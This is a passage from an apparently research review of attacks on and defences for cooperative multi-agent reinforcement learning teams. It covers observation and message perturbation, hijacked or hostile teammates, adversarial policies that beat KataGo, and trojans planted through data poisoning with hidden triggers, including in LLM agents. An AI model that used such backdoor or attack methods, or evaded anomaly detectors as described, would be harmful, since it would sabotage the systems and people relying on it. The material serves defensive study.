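The fall to 0% also overstates the effect of searching for the worst action, because the team won only 3.4% of games when the Stalker acted at random. Most of the damage came from losing one useful member out of five. The fast gradient sign method, which changes the Stalker's action without choosing a harmful replacement, did less harm than random behaviour, and the team still won 28.7% of games. The more durable finding is that an attacker who can falsify one agent's observations may not need to control the agent.

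Zhu and colleagues use a similar two-step design to attack teams that must earn reward while respecting safety limits. In one variant, the attacker tries to stay unnoticed by picking actions that keep the predicted task reward high. An operator who monitored only the team's score could miss that attack.

### Attacking without the model's parameters

An attacker without the victim's parameters usually trains a copy of the victim and uses the copy to compute gradients. This often works because an input that fools one model tends to fool others trained for the same task. To build the copy, the attacker needs either the original training simulator or records of what the agents observed and did.

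Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, took the second route. Their attacker trains copies that imitate the agents' recorded behaviour, and a policy that decides at each moment which agent to mislead and into which action. It then uses the copies to find a small change to that agent's observation that should produce the chosen action. This attacker can switch victims during the game, whereas Lin and colleagues fixed theirs in advance.

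Chen and colleagues tested the attack on eight tasks, including StarCraft battles and simulated football. In the four win-or-lose tasks with fewer than ten agents, the team's win rate fell from 100% to 0%. Larger teams held up better, apparently because more members could make up for the one being misled at any given time. A team of 27 marines, which normally won 94% of its games, still won 28% under attack, and 23% when an attack altered every member's observation at once. When the researchers reran the 2020 attack on a single fixed agent, an eight-marine team won 32% of its games and the 27-marine team won 47%.

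Chen and colleagues also tested whether an existing detector, which looks for abnormal actions, could catch their attack. They measured it with the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one figure with a maximum of 1. The detector scored between 0.36 and 0.71, lower than against any of the rival attacks they tried, but an operator with such a detector would often have had some warning.

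*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't require a copy of the agents. The attacker knows only what the agents observe, not what they do. The attack relies on the idea that teammates coordinate because they see roughly the same world. In StarCraft, for example, a team wins by firing together at the weakest enemy, and it loses this advantage if each member sees a different enemy as the weakest.

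To turn this into an attack, they train a network f to predict each agent's observation oᵢ from the observations of all the others, o₋ᵢ. The average error across the n agents,

L = (1/n) Σ ‖f(o₋ᵢ) − oᵢ‖²

is small when the agents' views agree. The attacker then looks for small changes to the observations that make L as large as possible. On the power grid, this might mean showing neighbouring inverters different voltages for the same street, so that each one corrects a different fault. Observations from 1,000 steps of play were enough to train the predictor.

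In a second attack, the attacker can't read the observations and can only add to them. If two agents are chasing one target, the attacker can shift the target's apparent position north for one and east for the other. Andam and colleagues extend this to many agents and features with a Hadamard matrix, a grid of +1s and −1s whose rows are all at right angles to each other. Each agent receives one row, multiplied by ε.

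Both attacks were tested on 22 tasks: ten in which agents gather food, six in a robot warehouse and six in StarCraft. In six of the ten food tasks, at least one of the two did at least as much damage as an attack built on an imitated copy. In StarCraft, the disagreement attack beat the imitation attack at many perturbation sizes on five of the six maps, and it nearly matched a white-box attack on two maps. The blind attack did worse in StarCraft and struggled to beat random noise on three maps. The disagreement attack lost some of its advantage in food and warehouse tasks where each agent saw only its immediate surroundings, because the predictor had little to learn from.

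Andam and colleagues also measured delay, which most studies ignore. In one food task, the agents took 6% longer to finish when the attacker could change each feature by 0.1, and 286% longer when it could change each by 0.75. In another task, some of the smaller changes made the agents finish up to 10% sooner. Slowing the agents down may be enough for an attacker who only wants to waste a company's electricity and computing time, and a test that counts only completed tasks would not detect this.

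### Altering messages between agents

When agents share information, their messages give an attacker another input to alter. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, studied an attacker that intercepts some of the messages sent to a single agent and changes them slightly. They assumed white-box access to examine the worst case. Earlier attacks had mostly picked the messages arbitrarily. Standen and colleagues instead used the gradient to estimate how strongly each incoming message could affect each agent. They then attacked the most exposed agent through its most influential messages, and only when the estimated effect was above a threshold.

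They also changed the attacker's aim. The usual aim is to make the agent choose a different action, but this may do little harm when several actions are about equally good. One of their alternatives pushes the agent towards the action it rates worst. Another gives more weight to worse actions without requiring the very worst, which may be too hard to induce.

Standen and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones in thirty scenarios drawn from simulated navigation, pursuit and road-junction tasks. Their method did the most damage in half of the scenarios, on average 42% more than the other attacks. In the other half, some teams did better under attack than without it. The method uses the agent's own ratings to tell good actions from bad, and the researchers concluded that some of their agents had not been trained well enough for those ratings to be accurate, so steering such an agent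 towards the action it rates worst may help it.

### When small changes do little

Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, report much smaller effects. With white-box access, they altered both the observations and the actions of agents chasing prey in a simple simulated world, with limits of 0.02 on observations and 0.05 on actions. Across 12 combinations of team and number of attacked agents, reward fell by between 0.5% and 9.9%. In the worst case, the attack lowered reward from 194.7 to 175.4, but random changes of the same size lowered it to 177.2, so using gradients added only about one percentage point to the loss.

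The limits were tighter than in most of the StarCraft experiments, but the tasks may matter as much. A StarCraft agent picks from a short list of actions, so a small change in their scores can replace "attack" with "retreat", and a battle ends in a win or a loss. In the chase, an action is a pair of numbers that shifts slightly when the observation does, and reward builds up gradually. In voltage control, each inverter sets an amount of reactive power, which can also shift slightly as in the chase, but operators judge the result by a fixed threshold as in a battle, counting a violation whenever voltage crosses the limit. The size of a reported effect therefore depends partly on where the line between success and failure lies. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the win rate fell from 98.9% to 0% while reward fell by about half.

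### Training with simulated attackers

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the team in simulation while it learns. The agents meet disturbed conditions often enough to learn to cope with them, but what they learn depends heavily on which attacks the developers choose.

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train teams against a breakdown of cooperation itself. At the start of each game, they split the team at random into two groups, and the simulated attacker tries to stop the groups from influencing each other. It measures influence by mutual information,

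I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. The attacker blanks out the features that carry the most information about the other group, so that the two groups can barely see each other. From time to time it also replaces an agent's action with the one least connected to what the other group is doing, which in StarCraft often means retreating. As the team improves, these forced actions become more frequent.

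Lee and colleagues compared this method with several older ones on six StarCraft maps. The table gives some of the average win rates on a map with the same two Stalkers and three Zealots that Lin and colleagues used. "Wolfpack" is an earlier attack that disrupts one agent's actions and then attacks the teammates that react to it.

| Team trained against | No attack | Random disturbance | Fast gradient sign | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
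|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.6% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 39.2% | 3.1% |
| Fast gradient sign | 96.5% | 85.7% | 95.7% | 61.4% | 6.2% |
| Wolfpack | 98.9% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 92.7% | 13.5% |
| Interaction-breaking | 99.5% | 93.3% | 89.8% | 83.4% | 78.7% |

All four teams look equally good without an attack (first column). Under attack, each of the two older defences does best against the attack it trained on but nearly collapses against the new one. The new method does well against every attack in the table, although each older defence still beats it against the attack that defence trained on. A future attack may still defeat the new method, since the Wolfpack defence also looked strong until someone tried interaction-breaking. Lee and colleagues didn't test their teams against the attacks of Lin, Andam or Chen and their colleagues.

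Another of their tests helps to explain the 2020 result. They disabled one randomly chosen unit on the same map, with no attacker. The ordinary team won none of its games, while the team trained with interaction-breaking won 81.7%. So four units can usually win this battle, and the ordinary team lost because it had never learned to play without its fifth member. On this map, at least, the weakness came more from training than from the task. On a map with only three units a side, losing one was much harder to overcome, and the team trained with interaction-breaking won just 25%.

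The evidence on whether adversarial training reduces ordinary performance is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that, without an attack, their adversarially trained teams won at least as often as undefended ones on all six maps, though training took about 18% longer. Most of these win rates were close to 100%, so a small loss of skill might not show, but their teams also did better than undefended ones on three less predictable maps. The protection was weaker on those three maps, however, and on one of them the win rate fell from 78.1% without an attack to 48.8% under interaction-breaking.

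Chen and colleagues trained teams with ROMANCE, an older method that uses a varied set of simulated attackers. In six win-or-lose tasks, these teams' win rates without attacks were 2 to 10 percentage points lower than those of undefended teams. The adaptive attack still reduced their win rates to 0% in four of the six tasks. Lee and colleagues ran ROMANCE on two of the same maps and found no drop in win rates without attacks, so the drop may depend on how carefully developers tune the training. Simulated attacks can also be too strong for teams to learn from. Lee and colleagues got the best results for their five-member team by attacking at most one member at a time.

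In Guo, Liu and Zhou's experiments, defences did not always reduce the loss from an attack. With all three agents under attack, one undefended team lost 5.4% of its reward, while versions of it trained with three different defences lost between 6.6% and 7.0%. They suggest that better training gives the attacker more accurate gradients to follow. This is possible, but scores varied so much between episodes that gaps this small could be due to chance. One of the defended teams had the lowest score of the four, both with and without an attack.

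### The access that simulations assume

In a simulation, researchers can run the same task with only the observations altered, so they can be confident that the alteration caused the loss. They can also search for the most damaging alteration for as long as they like, which no grid company would allow on a working network. The damage they find is a lower bound because the search can miss worse alterations, as the table of defences illustrates.

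The researchers decide what access the attacker has. Andam and colleagues say they study how to generate harmful changes, not how an attacker gains the ability to inject them. They compare their two settings to intercepting data in transit and to feeding false signals to a GPS receiver. Both attacks happen in practice, but an attacker on a real grid would also have to get past any encryption, alter the readings in time for each decision, and avoid values that an operator's routine checks would reject.

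A "black-box" attack can also require a great deal of access. Chen and colleagues' attacker never sees the agents' parameters, but it can take full control of an agent's actions while it prepares the attack. They justify this by noting that a driver can take the wheel of a self-driving car. An attacker who could do that across a real fleet would have simpler ways to cause harm than altering the cars' sensor inputs. The win rates in these experiments therefore help estimate how much damage an attacker could do after gaining access, but a grid operator could not use them to estimate how likely an attacker is to gain it.

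## Experiments with unfamiliar conditions and unfamiliar partners

A team of agents can fail even when all its readings are accurate, if it meets a situation unlike any in its training. The other members make up much of each agent's situation, so changing one of them can be enough to cause a failure.

### Why a team depends on its own habits

Suppose two companies each train a fleet of warehouse robots. When two robots meet head-on in an aisle, each moves to its own right in the first fleet and to its own left in the second. Both conventions work within their own fleet. But if a robot from the second fleet joins the first, it and an oncoming robot will move to the same side of the aisle and block each other. Neither has learned what to do next, because no partner blocked it in training.

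Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trace this fragility to what training optimises. A team of N agents that trains together maximises

J(π₁, …, π_N) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], with τ ~ (π₁, …, π_N)

Here τ is one complete run of observations and actions, and the expectation is an average over such runs. All N policies together determine which runs occur, so replacing one member with an independently trained agent produces a different distribution of runs, for which the other members were never optimised. Their parameters, sensors and task stay the same, but they now face situations that their old partner's behaviour had prevented.

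Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a signalling game. One agent sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends a letter from A to D. Its partner either guesses the number, earning 1 if right and −1 if wrong, or declines to guess and earns 0. A pair that trains together can score 1 every time with any of the 24 possible codes. If two pairs' codes differ only by a swap of two letters, a guesser from one pair will be wrong half the time with a sender from the other, and will average 0. If the sender's code is random, the guesser will average −0.5, which is worse than not guessing, and a hostile sender could choose a code that makes every guess wrong.

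The losses can be just as large when the unfamiliar partner was trained with the same software. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, used a task in which four agents start at the centre of a small grid and must each reach a different goal. Agents trained by a standard method scored 990.0 with copies of themselves, but only 77.4 with partners from other training runs, which differed only in the random numbers used.

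*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of the warehouse problem in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The agent relied on the two cooks circling each other clockwise. It scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a partner that moved counterclockwise, because each waited for the other to get out of the way.

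### Thirteen disturbances and 82,620 measurements

Li and colleagues' October 2025 study of robustness and resilience tested how well cooperation under normal conditions predicts performance under disturbance. They used 18 tasks in four simulated environments, based on robot hands, drone swarms, city traffic and the kind of voltage control that Wang and colleagues studied. The hand and drone simulations are close enough to the physical machines for policies to transfer, and the traffic and voltage simulations use data from real roads and grids.

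The researchers varied 15 training settings one at a time, which gave 34 versions of the training. With 18 tasks and five random seeds, this produced 3,060 trained teams. Each team received 27 scores: one for ordinary cooperation, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience. The researchers count each score as an experiment, for a total of 82,620.

Written out, the robustness and resilience scores are:

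J_robust(π) = E_{u∼U} E_{s₀∼ρ₀} E_{π,u} [ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], summed from t = 0

J_resilient(π) = E_{u∼U} E_{sᵤ∼ρᵤ} E_π [ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], summed from t = tᵤ

The disturbance u acts throughout the first sum and has ended by time tᵤ, when the second sum begins. The starting states s₀ come from the usual distribution ρ₀, and the states sᵤ come from a distribution ρᵤ of states that the disturbance leaves behind.

Six of the 13 disturbances altered the agents' observations and six altered their actions. In each group, the change was random, chosen to do as much immediate harm as possible, or learned by an attacking agent, and it affected either all the agents slightly or one agent more heavily. The thirteenth changed physical properties of the environment, such as mass and speed, and its recorded result was the worst of 50 variations.

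Teams that cooperated better in ordinary conditions were also more robust and more resilient under mild disturbance. The more a disturbance reduced performance, the weaker this link became, in a nearly linear trend (r = 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience). A developer can therefore reasonably concentrate on ordinary performance if they expect only small sensor errors, but not if they expect an attacker to cause severe disturbance.

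Robustness to one kind of disturbance was also a poor guide to robustness to another. Teams that coped with altered actions did not reliably cope with altered observations or a changed environment, and teams that coped with a slight disturbance to every member did not reliably cope with a heavy disturbance to one. Li and colleagues call these properties uncorrelated, but their statistical tests show only that correlations are significantly lower across these categories than within them. That is still enough to make a single robustness score misleading.

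The training method also affected robustness. MADDPG, which adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training, produced teams that better withstood disturbed actions. MAPPO and a related method, HAPPO, did better with disturbed observations, which Li and colleagues attribute to the methods' centralised critic.

Some easy changes helped in every case. Li and colleagues got better results when the critic learned faster than the agents, and when they used a type of artificial neuron that never shuts off completely. Several standard practices made results worse on average, including giving all agents the same network. Agents that share a network can't specialise as well, and Li and colleagues argue that they are also more vulnerable when a disturbance affects their teammates.

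In these experiments, robustness and resilience also kept changing after ordinary performance had levelled off. Two saved versions of a team could therefore have the same ordinary score but respond differently to a disturbance. Choosing the version with the best combined score instead of the last one improved results.

With the best settings for each task, cooperation improved by an average of 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. When Li and colleagues applied these settings to ERNIE, a method designed to make teams robust, the gains were 89.43%, 65.83% and 82.96%. The first set of figures is probably optimistic, because they selected the settings using the same scores they then reported. The improvement might be smaller against an attack that isn't among the 13 disturbances tested.

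In the heaviest action disturbance, the attacking policy had a weight of only 20% in one agent's behaviour. The agent still acted mostly as its teammates expected, so the study provides little evidence about a partner that is hostile all the time.

### Searching for the worst conditions

Storms and faults produce unfamiliar conditions by chance, but an attacker can search for the most harmful ones. One way is to train an agent of its own to follow an adversarial policy. The agent earns more when the victim does worse, so it looks for the policy that minimises

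U_victim(π_victim, π_attacker)

where U_victim is the victim's expected total reward. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, credit the idea to 2019 work by Adam Gleave and colleagues on games between two opponents.

Weaknesses are easier to find if the victim doesn't change. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it so that it can't develop new faults. This is sensible, but it means that any weakness an attacker finds in a copy will still be there in the working system.

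An attacker can use an agent that is neither the victim's opponent nor its partner. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystander agents that took no part in the victims' task and affected them only through the shared environment. The researchers did not know the victims' rewards, so they rewarded the bystanders for visible signs of failure, such as damage to the victims and delays to their task. The bystanders reduced win rates by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft maps. In simulated driving, they reduced success by 80% on a highway and 40% at an intersection.

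The car chargers on the power grid could act as bystanders of this kind. Their owner could attack without joining the team of inverters or breaking into anything, but would need a good simulator to practise in. Peng and colleagues needed 2 million practice games on one map, and a grid company would notice that many trials on the real grid.

### Attack and defence in Go

The board game Go offers an unusually full record of what happens when developers try to repair such weaknesses. Although Go has two opponents and no teamwork, it is a useful comparison because the best Go programs learn mostly by playing against themselves, so they too train with a narrow range of players.

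*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network on any position, but could not read its parameters. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then tricks it into letting the ring be captured. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions, or "visits", before each move. KataGo already plays better than any human at 64 visits.

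A Go expert on the research team learned the ring attack and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs. The *Adversarial policies in Go* site lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt among the other programs with the same weakness.

The likely cause is that such rings were rare in the programs' training. The online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* reports that KataGo's evaluations of many positions with rings changed dramatically within two months once a few tenths of a percent of its practice games started from such positions. This suggests, according to the discussion, that these positions had previously been much rarer in training, too rare for the program to learn a general way of handling them.

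*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for Go programs. The first, KataGo's own, added positions from known attacks to training. The second alternated between training an attacker and training the program to beat it, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of the program's training games were against the latest attacker. The third replaced the type of neural network that these programs share, in case its design caused the vulnerability.

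The first defence stopped the original attacker completely, and with the second the program learned to win more than 95% of its games against each attacker it trained against, but new attackers beat both defences.

| Version of KataGo | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | Offers of stones ("gift" attack) | 512 | 91% |
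| December 2023, trained on attack positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on more attack positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker in the series, ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attacker | 512 | 81% |

The new network design also failed. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays against opponents like itself gains little from exploring other kinds of position.

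The defences did help, as the attackers' win rates at high search are well below the original 97%. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page of the project's site, reports that the attacker in the last row won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, so more search can repair some weaknesses. But attacking still took less computing than defending. The gift attacker used 6% of the computing used to train its victim, and the attacker in the last row used less than 5%. That attacker still needed about 500 days on one data-centre chip (or one day on 500 chips) to win most games at 256 visits, which a company could afford but most hobbyists could not.

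The attackers were ahead in the last published round. The newest network Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. The KataGo project announced stronger networks in March and April 2026 without mentioning resistance to these attacks, and nobody seems to have published an attack on the newer networks. Their greater strength is no reason to assume the weakness is gone, since KataGo was already superhuman when it lost to the ring attacks.

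Cooperative teams might do worse than Go programs, which train against an opponent. Lauffer and colleagues point out that self-play between opponents rewards each side for finding the other's mistakes, and so tends to correct them. In a cooperative game, exploiting a teammate's weakness lowers the reward for both, so agents learn to avoid the situations that would expose it.

### One hostile teammate

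An attacker could place a hostile agent inside a team by hijacking a member, joining an open system as a participant, or planting a trigger in a member before use. Liu and colleagues studied hijacking. Their attacker controls one agent's actions and can affect what the other agents observe only through those actions.

The experiments compared four ways of using the hijacked agent. In the first, the attacker makes it act randomly at random moments. In the second, the attacker waits for moments when the agent's original policy strongly prefers one action, on the assumption that the action matters most then. In the third, the attacker predicts how the teammates will respond and chooses the action that would change their behaviour most. In the fourth, the attacker learns directly to minimise the team's reward. Where the attacker lacked access to the agents' policies, it first watched the team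 and trained models to imitate those policies.

Across three tasks, the second method reduced the team's reward by 33% to 89.6%. The smallest loss came in a task where three agents spread out to cover three landmarks, and the largest came in a StarCraft battle between two squads of three marines.

It is unclear how much of this damage came from misleading the teammates and how much from losing one member of a small team. When the attacker controlled all the hijacked agent's moves, random actions did about as much damage as clever ones in two of the three tasks. All four methods reduced the StarCraft win rate from 95.5% to 0%. In the landmark task, the average number of landmarks the team covered fell from 1.61 to 0.50 with random actions and 0.49 with the most harmful method. Lee and colleagues had found that a three-unit squad struggles after losing any unit, even with special training.

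The methods differed more in effect when the attacker interfered less often. When an attacker with white-box access controlled a quarter of the moves, the StarCraft team won 32% of its games under random actions and 18% under well-timed ones. The main advantage of a learned attack may therefore be that it does the same damage with fewer suspicious moves.

Replays also show the hijacked agent misleading its teammates. In the landmark task, it sometimes left a landmark just as a teammate arrived at another, and the teammate then stood between two empty landmarks for the rest of the game. In StarCraft, it sometimes drew a teammate into attacking and then ran away.

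Li, Guo and colleagues designed an attack to produce this kind of misdirection. Their attacker has no access to the victims' parameters and can't choose which agent it controls. They start from the measure of influence that Lee and colleagues used, the mutual information between the attacker's action and a victim's next action. An attacker could maximise this quantity by conforming, because an agent that acts as its teammates would expect is also highly informative about them. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore isolate the attacker's influence on the victim and train the attacker to increase only that.

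Influence alone might not hurt the team, because a victim can change its action without making the outcome worse. A second agent therefore learns by trial and error which action by each victim would lead to the worst joint result in the long run, and the attacker tries to steer each victim towards that action. Li, Guo and colleagues call this adversarial minority influence, after the social psychology of small groups that sway majorities.

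The attack succeeded in StarCraft and in simulations where several agents control parts of one robot body. It also worked on a swarm of physical robots, and Li, Guo and colleagues describe this as the first successful attack of its kind on real robots. This is stronger evidence than simulation alone, because the attacker learned its policy in a simulator and the policy still worked on physical robots. However, the attacker had access to the full state of the simulated world during training, although not during the attack.

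### Practising with strangers

Researchers in zero-shot coordination try to train agents that can work with partners they have never trained with. They usually create a varied population of partners and train one agent to do well on average across them. Developers can vary the partners by using different random seeds, by saving them at different stages of training, or by rewarding them for behaving differently.

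This kind of variety often covers too little. In Kang and colleagues' four-goal task, four methods based on varied partners scored between 127.6 and 236.3 with partners from other training runs, which is better than 77.4 but far below 990.

Kang and colleagues get more useful variety by "blocking" states. They pick a few states of the task and penalise partners for visiting or approaching them:

R̃ = R − α if the next state is blocked, and R̃ = R otherwise

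Here R is the ordinary reward and α is the size of the penalty. Each partner has to do the job in a different way. The main agent then trains with these partners without being told which states they avoid. Agents trained this way scored 957.2 with partners from other runs of the same method.

Kang and colleagues also tested their agents with people and with partners trained by other methods, but not with partners trying to cause harm. Their training even steers away from the worst partners. Blocking a state that the task depends on, such as the place where a cook picks up plates, produces a partner so bad that the main agent learns little from it, so the method gradually blocks such states less often. This prepares the agent well for a clumsy human but leaves out much of what it would need to see to handle an attack.

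Ni and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that an agent trained with many partners may settle on one generic strategy that works tolerably with everyone. They sort partners into groups that work well together, train a specialist for each group, and use another network to infer a new partner's intentions and pick the matching specialist. In Overcooked, this did better than a single generalist. They too tested only unfamiliar teammates, not hostile ones. A hostile teammate might imitate one group until the matching specialist was chosen and then change its behaviour, and the experiments don't show how quickly the agent would notice.

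### Training against a partner that means harm

Developers could train a cooperative agent against a partner that tries to lower its score, as they do in competitive games. Lauffer and colleagues explain that this tends to fail because, in a game that needs two players, the hostile partner soon learns to refuse to help. The agent can't succeed alone, so it learns nothing from the training.

Their remedy, rational policy gradient, limits how the hostile partner may behave. Its policy must be the best possible response to at least one policy that a teammate might have:

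maximise Oᵢ(π₁, …, π_m), subject to πᵢ ∈ BR(π′₋ᵢ) for some π′₋ᵢ

Oᵢ is the partner's hostile aim, π′₋ᵢ is some set of policies for the other agents, and BR is the set of best responses to them. The counterclockwise cook passes this test, because it would work perfectly with another counterclockwise cook. A cook who blocks the plates all day fails it, because blocking the plates is not a good strategy with any teammate.

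Enforcing the limit directly is difficult, so Lauffer and colleagues add a "manipulator" for each hostile partner. The partner is trained only to cooperate well with its manipulator. The manipulator changes its behaviour so that the partner learns habits that will clash with the victim's. After training, the developers discard the manipulators.

The trained agents faced hostile partners in a game where two agents must collect coins of the same colour without seeing each other. An agent trained by ordinary self-play scored 0.98 under normal conditions, but only 0.16 against the more damaging of two hostile partners that obeyed the limit. Two agents trained with the new method scored 0.72 and 0.84 against the same kind of attack.

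Against a hostile partner with no such limit, every agent scored 0.0, including those trained with the new method, because the partner collected no coins and nobody can score alone in this game. Better training can't help in such a task, but it can when the remaining members are able to finish the job, as in the StarCraft battle that Lee and colleagues' specially trained team usually won with four units out of five.

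A real attacker has no reason to obey the limit except to avoid suspicion. An inverter that behaves as if it belonged to some other well-run grid would look like a compatibility problem, which rational policy gradient prepares a team to handle. The grid also needs a way to detect and disconnect an inverter that openly works against its neighbours.

### Looking for failures before deployment

Developers can also search for situations in which a trained team fails without anyone interfering. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) proposes a way to do this for agents that estimate the future reward of each available action. Agents that share one reward should estimate roughly the same total from the same situation. If one agent estimates 100 and its teammate estimates 20, at least one of them is wrong, and they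 may be about to act on incompatible plans.

The method measures this disagreement at the start of a task by adding up the differences between every pair of agents:

D(s) = Σ_{i<j} | Qᵢᵐᵃˣ − Qⱼᵐᵃˣ |

where Qᵢᵐᵃˣ is agent i's estimate for its best action. The tester runs the task only if D(s) is above a threshold, set so that about one starting position in ten qualifies. Checking a position takes one quick calculation per agent, while running the task can take hundreds of steps.

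Gross and colleagues counted a run as a failure if its reward was about as low as in the worst 5% of random runs. In the best case they highlight, one agent must guide another to a target with signals, and 18.2% of the selected tests failed, compared with 5.0% of random ones. With separately trained agents on the same task, the method found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs, while random testing needed 25,000 runs to find 1,250. The method helped little in a coin-collecting task with separately trained agents, where the starting position had little effect on the result.

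Gross and colleagues tested undisturbed teams, with no hostile or unfamiliar partners. Their method also needs access to the agents' internal estimates, which developers have for their own systems but not for a partner that another company built. It finds only situations in which the agents disagree. If the agents share a blind spot, as copies of one Go program do, they may all be confident about a position they are about to lose.

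## Experiments with trojans in single models and teams

An attacker who plants a trojan deliberately creates the kind of blind spot that copies of one agent can share by accident. The attacker also chooses the trigger that exposes it, and so can delay the failure until they want it.

### How an attacker plants a trojan

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes data poisoning as the most common way to insert a trojan. The attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour, and the model learns this association alongside its ordinary task. Someone with access to the finished model, such as a training contractor, can instead retrain it or edit its parameters. An attacker can also publish an altered copy of a well-known model under an almost identical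 name and wait for people to download it.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a trojan as a policy with two branches. In simplified form:

p(a | x) = p_bad(a | x) if T(x) = 1

p(a | x) = p_good(a | x) if T(x) = 0

Here x is everything the agent observes or remembers, a is its action, and T(x) equals 1 only when the trigger is present. The attacker trains the model to do harm when the trigger is present and to do its ordinary job well otherwise. Acceptance tests almost never contain the trigger, so they measure only the ordinary behaviour, and running more of them doesn't help. Matsuoka adds that a trigger can be a combination of conditions, such as a topic and a particular set of permissions, so a model that passes its tests in a chat window may still misbehave inside a team.

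Researchers usually report two figures for a trojan. The attack success rate is how often the trigger produces the planted behaviour or, for a team playing a game, the percentage by which the trigger reduces the team's usual number of wins. The loss of clean performance is how much worse the altered model does than the original when there is no trigger.

### One altered agent in a trained team

In *BLAST*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trojan in one agent could defeat a cooperative team. The attacker either contributes an agent to the team or is a contractor who trains the agents for someone else. In both cases, the attacker starts with a well-trained team and retrains one agent while keeping the other agents' policies fixed.

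The trigger is a short sequence of movements by an outside unit. In StarCraft, an enemy unit controlled by the attacker moves west, east, west and east again at set distances from the altered agent. Each move is legal, and no single observation contains the whole sequence, but the agent's network has a memory, so it can learn to recognise the sequence. The attacker inserts the sequence into 2% or 5% of the training games. For the next 20 or 40 steps, the agent earns a reward planted by the attacker, and otherwise it earns the team's ordinary reward.

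The planted reward has two parts:

r = (1 − λ) r_fail + λ r_dev, with r_fail = − Σ_{i≠k} ‖ ôᵢ − fᵢ ‖

Here k is the altered agent, ôᵢ is what teammate i observes after k's harmful action, and fᵢ is what that teammate observed at the worst moment in a set of recorded games. r_fail rises as the teammates get closer to that failure. The other part, r_dev, counts the teammates whose next action changes because of k's action. To calculate it, the simulator plays one step with k's original action, rewinds, and replays the step with the harmful one. The teammates act identically both times, so any later difference comes from the altered agent and not from their influence on it. Fang and colleagues took this idea from Li, Guo and colleagues' attack with a hostile teammate, which needs no trigger.

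The attack worked best when the reward combined both parts. On a map with eight marines, the success rate was 84.4% with r_fail alone, 16.4% with r_dev alone and 96.7% with the two weighted equally. Changing what teammates do causes little harm unless the attacker also steers them towards failure.

Fang and colleagues attacked teams trained with QMIX, MAPPO and VDN, a simpler relative of QMIX that adds up the agents' individual scores. The table gives the StarCraft win rates.

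| Team | Training method | Clean team | Altered team, no trigger | Altered team, trigger | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 marines | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% | 96.7% |
| 8 marines | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% | 95.1% |
| 8 marines | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% | 81.1% |
| 3 marines | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 marines | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 marines | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% | 86.5% |
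| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% | 95.5% |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% | 98.0% |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% | 83.0% |

Without the trigger, the altered teams earned only 1.5% to 3.8% less reward than clean ones. Their win rates fell somewhat more, by up to 7 percentage points for MAPPO. A customer could notice this gap by comparing the altered team with a clean copy, but customers who outsource training usually have only the altered one.

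In replays, the altered agent leaves the battle and moves about within sight of its teammates. Some follow it into bad positions, the team stops concentrating its fire, and the enemy kills the other agents before the altered one. It is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from this misdirection. Lee and colleagues found that an ordinary team of two Stalkers and three Zealots won no games with one unit disabled, so on that map an agent that merely stopped working might do as much harm. The eight-marine results are better evidence that misdirection adds to the damage. When Chen and colleagues misled one fixed member of such a team, it still won 32% of its games, compared with 3% to 18% here, although the two groups trained their teams separately.

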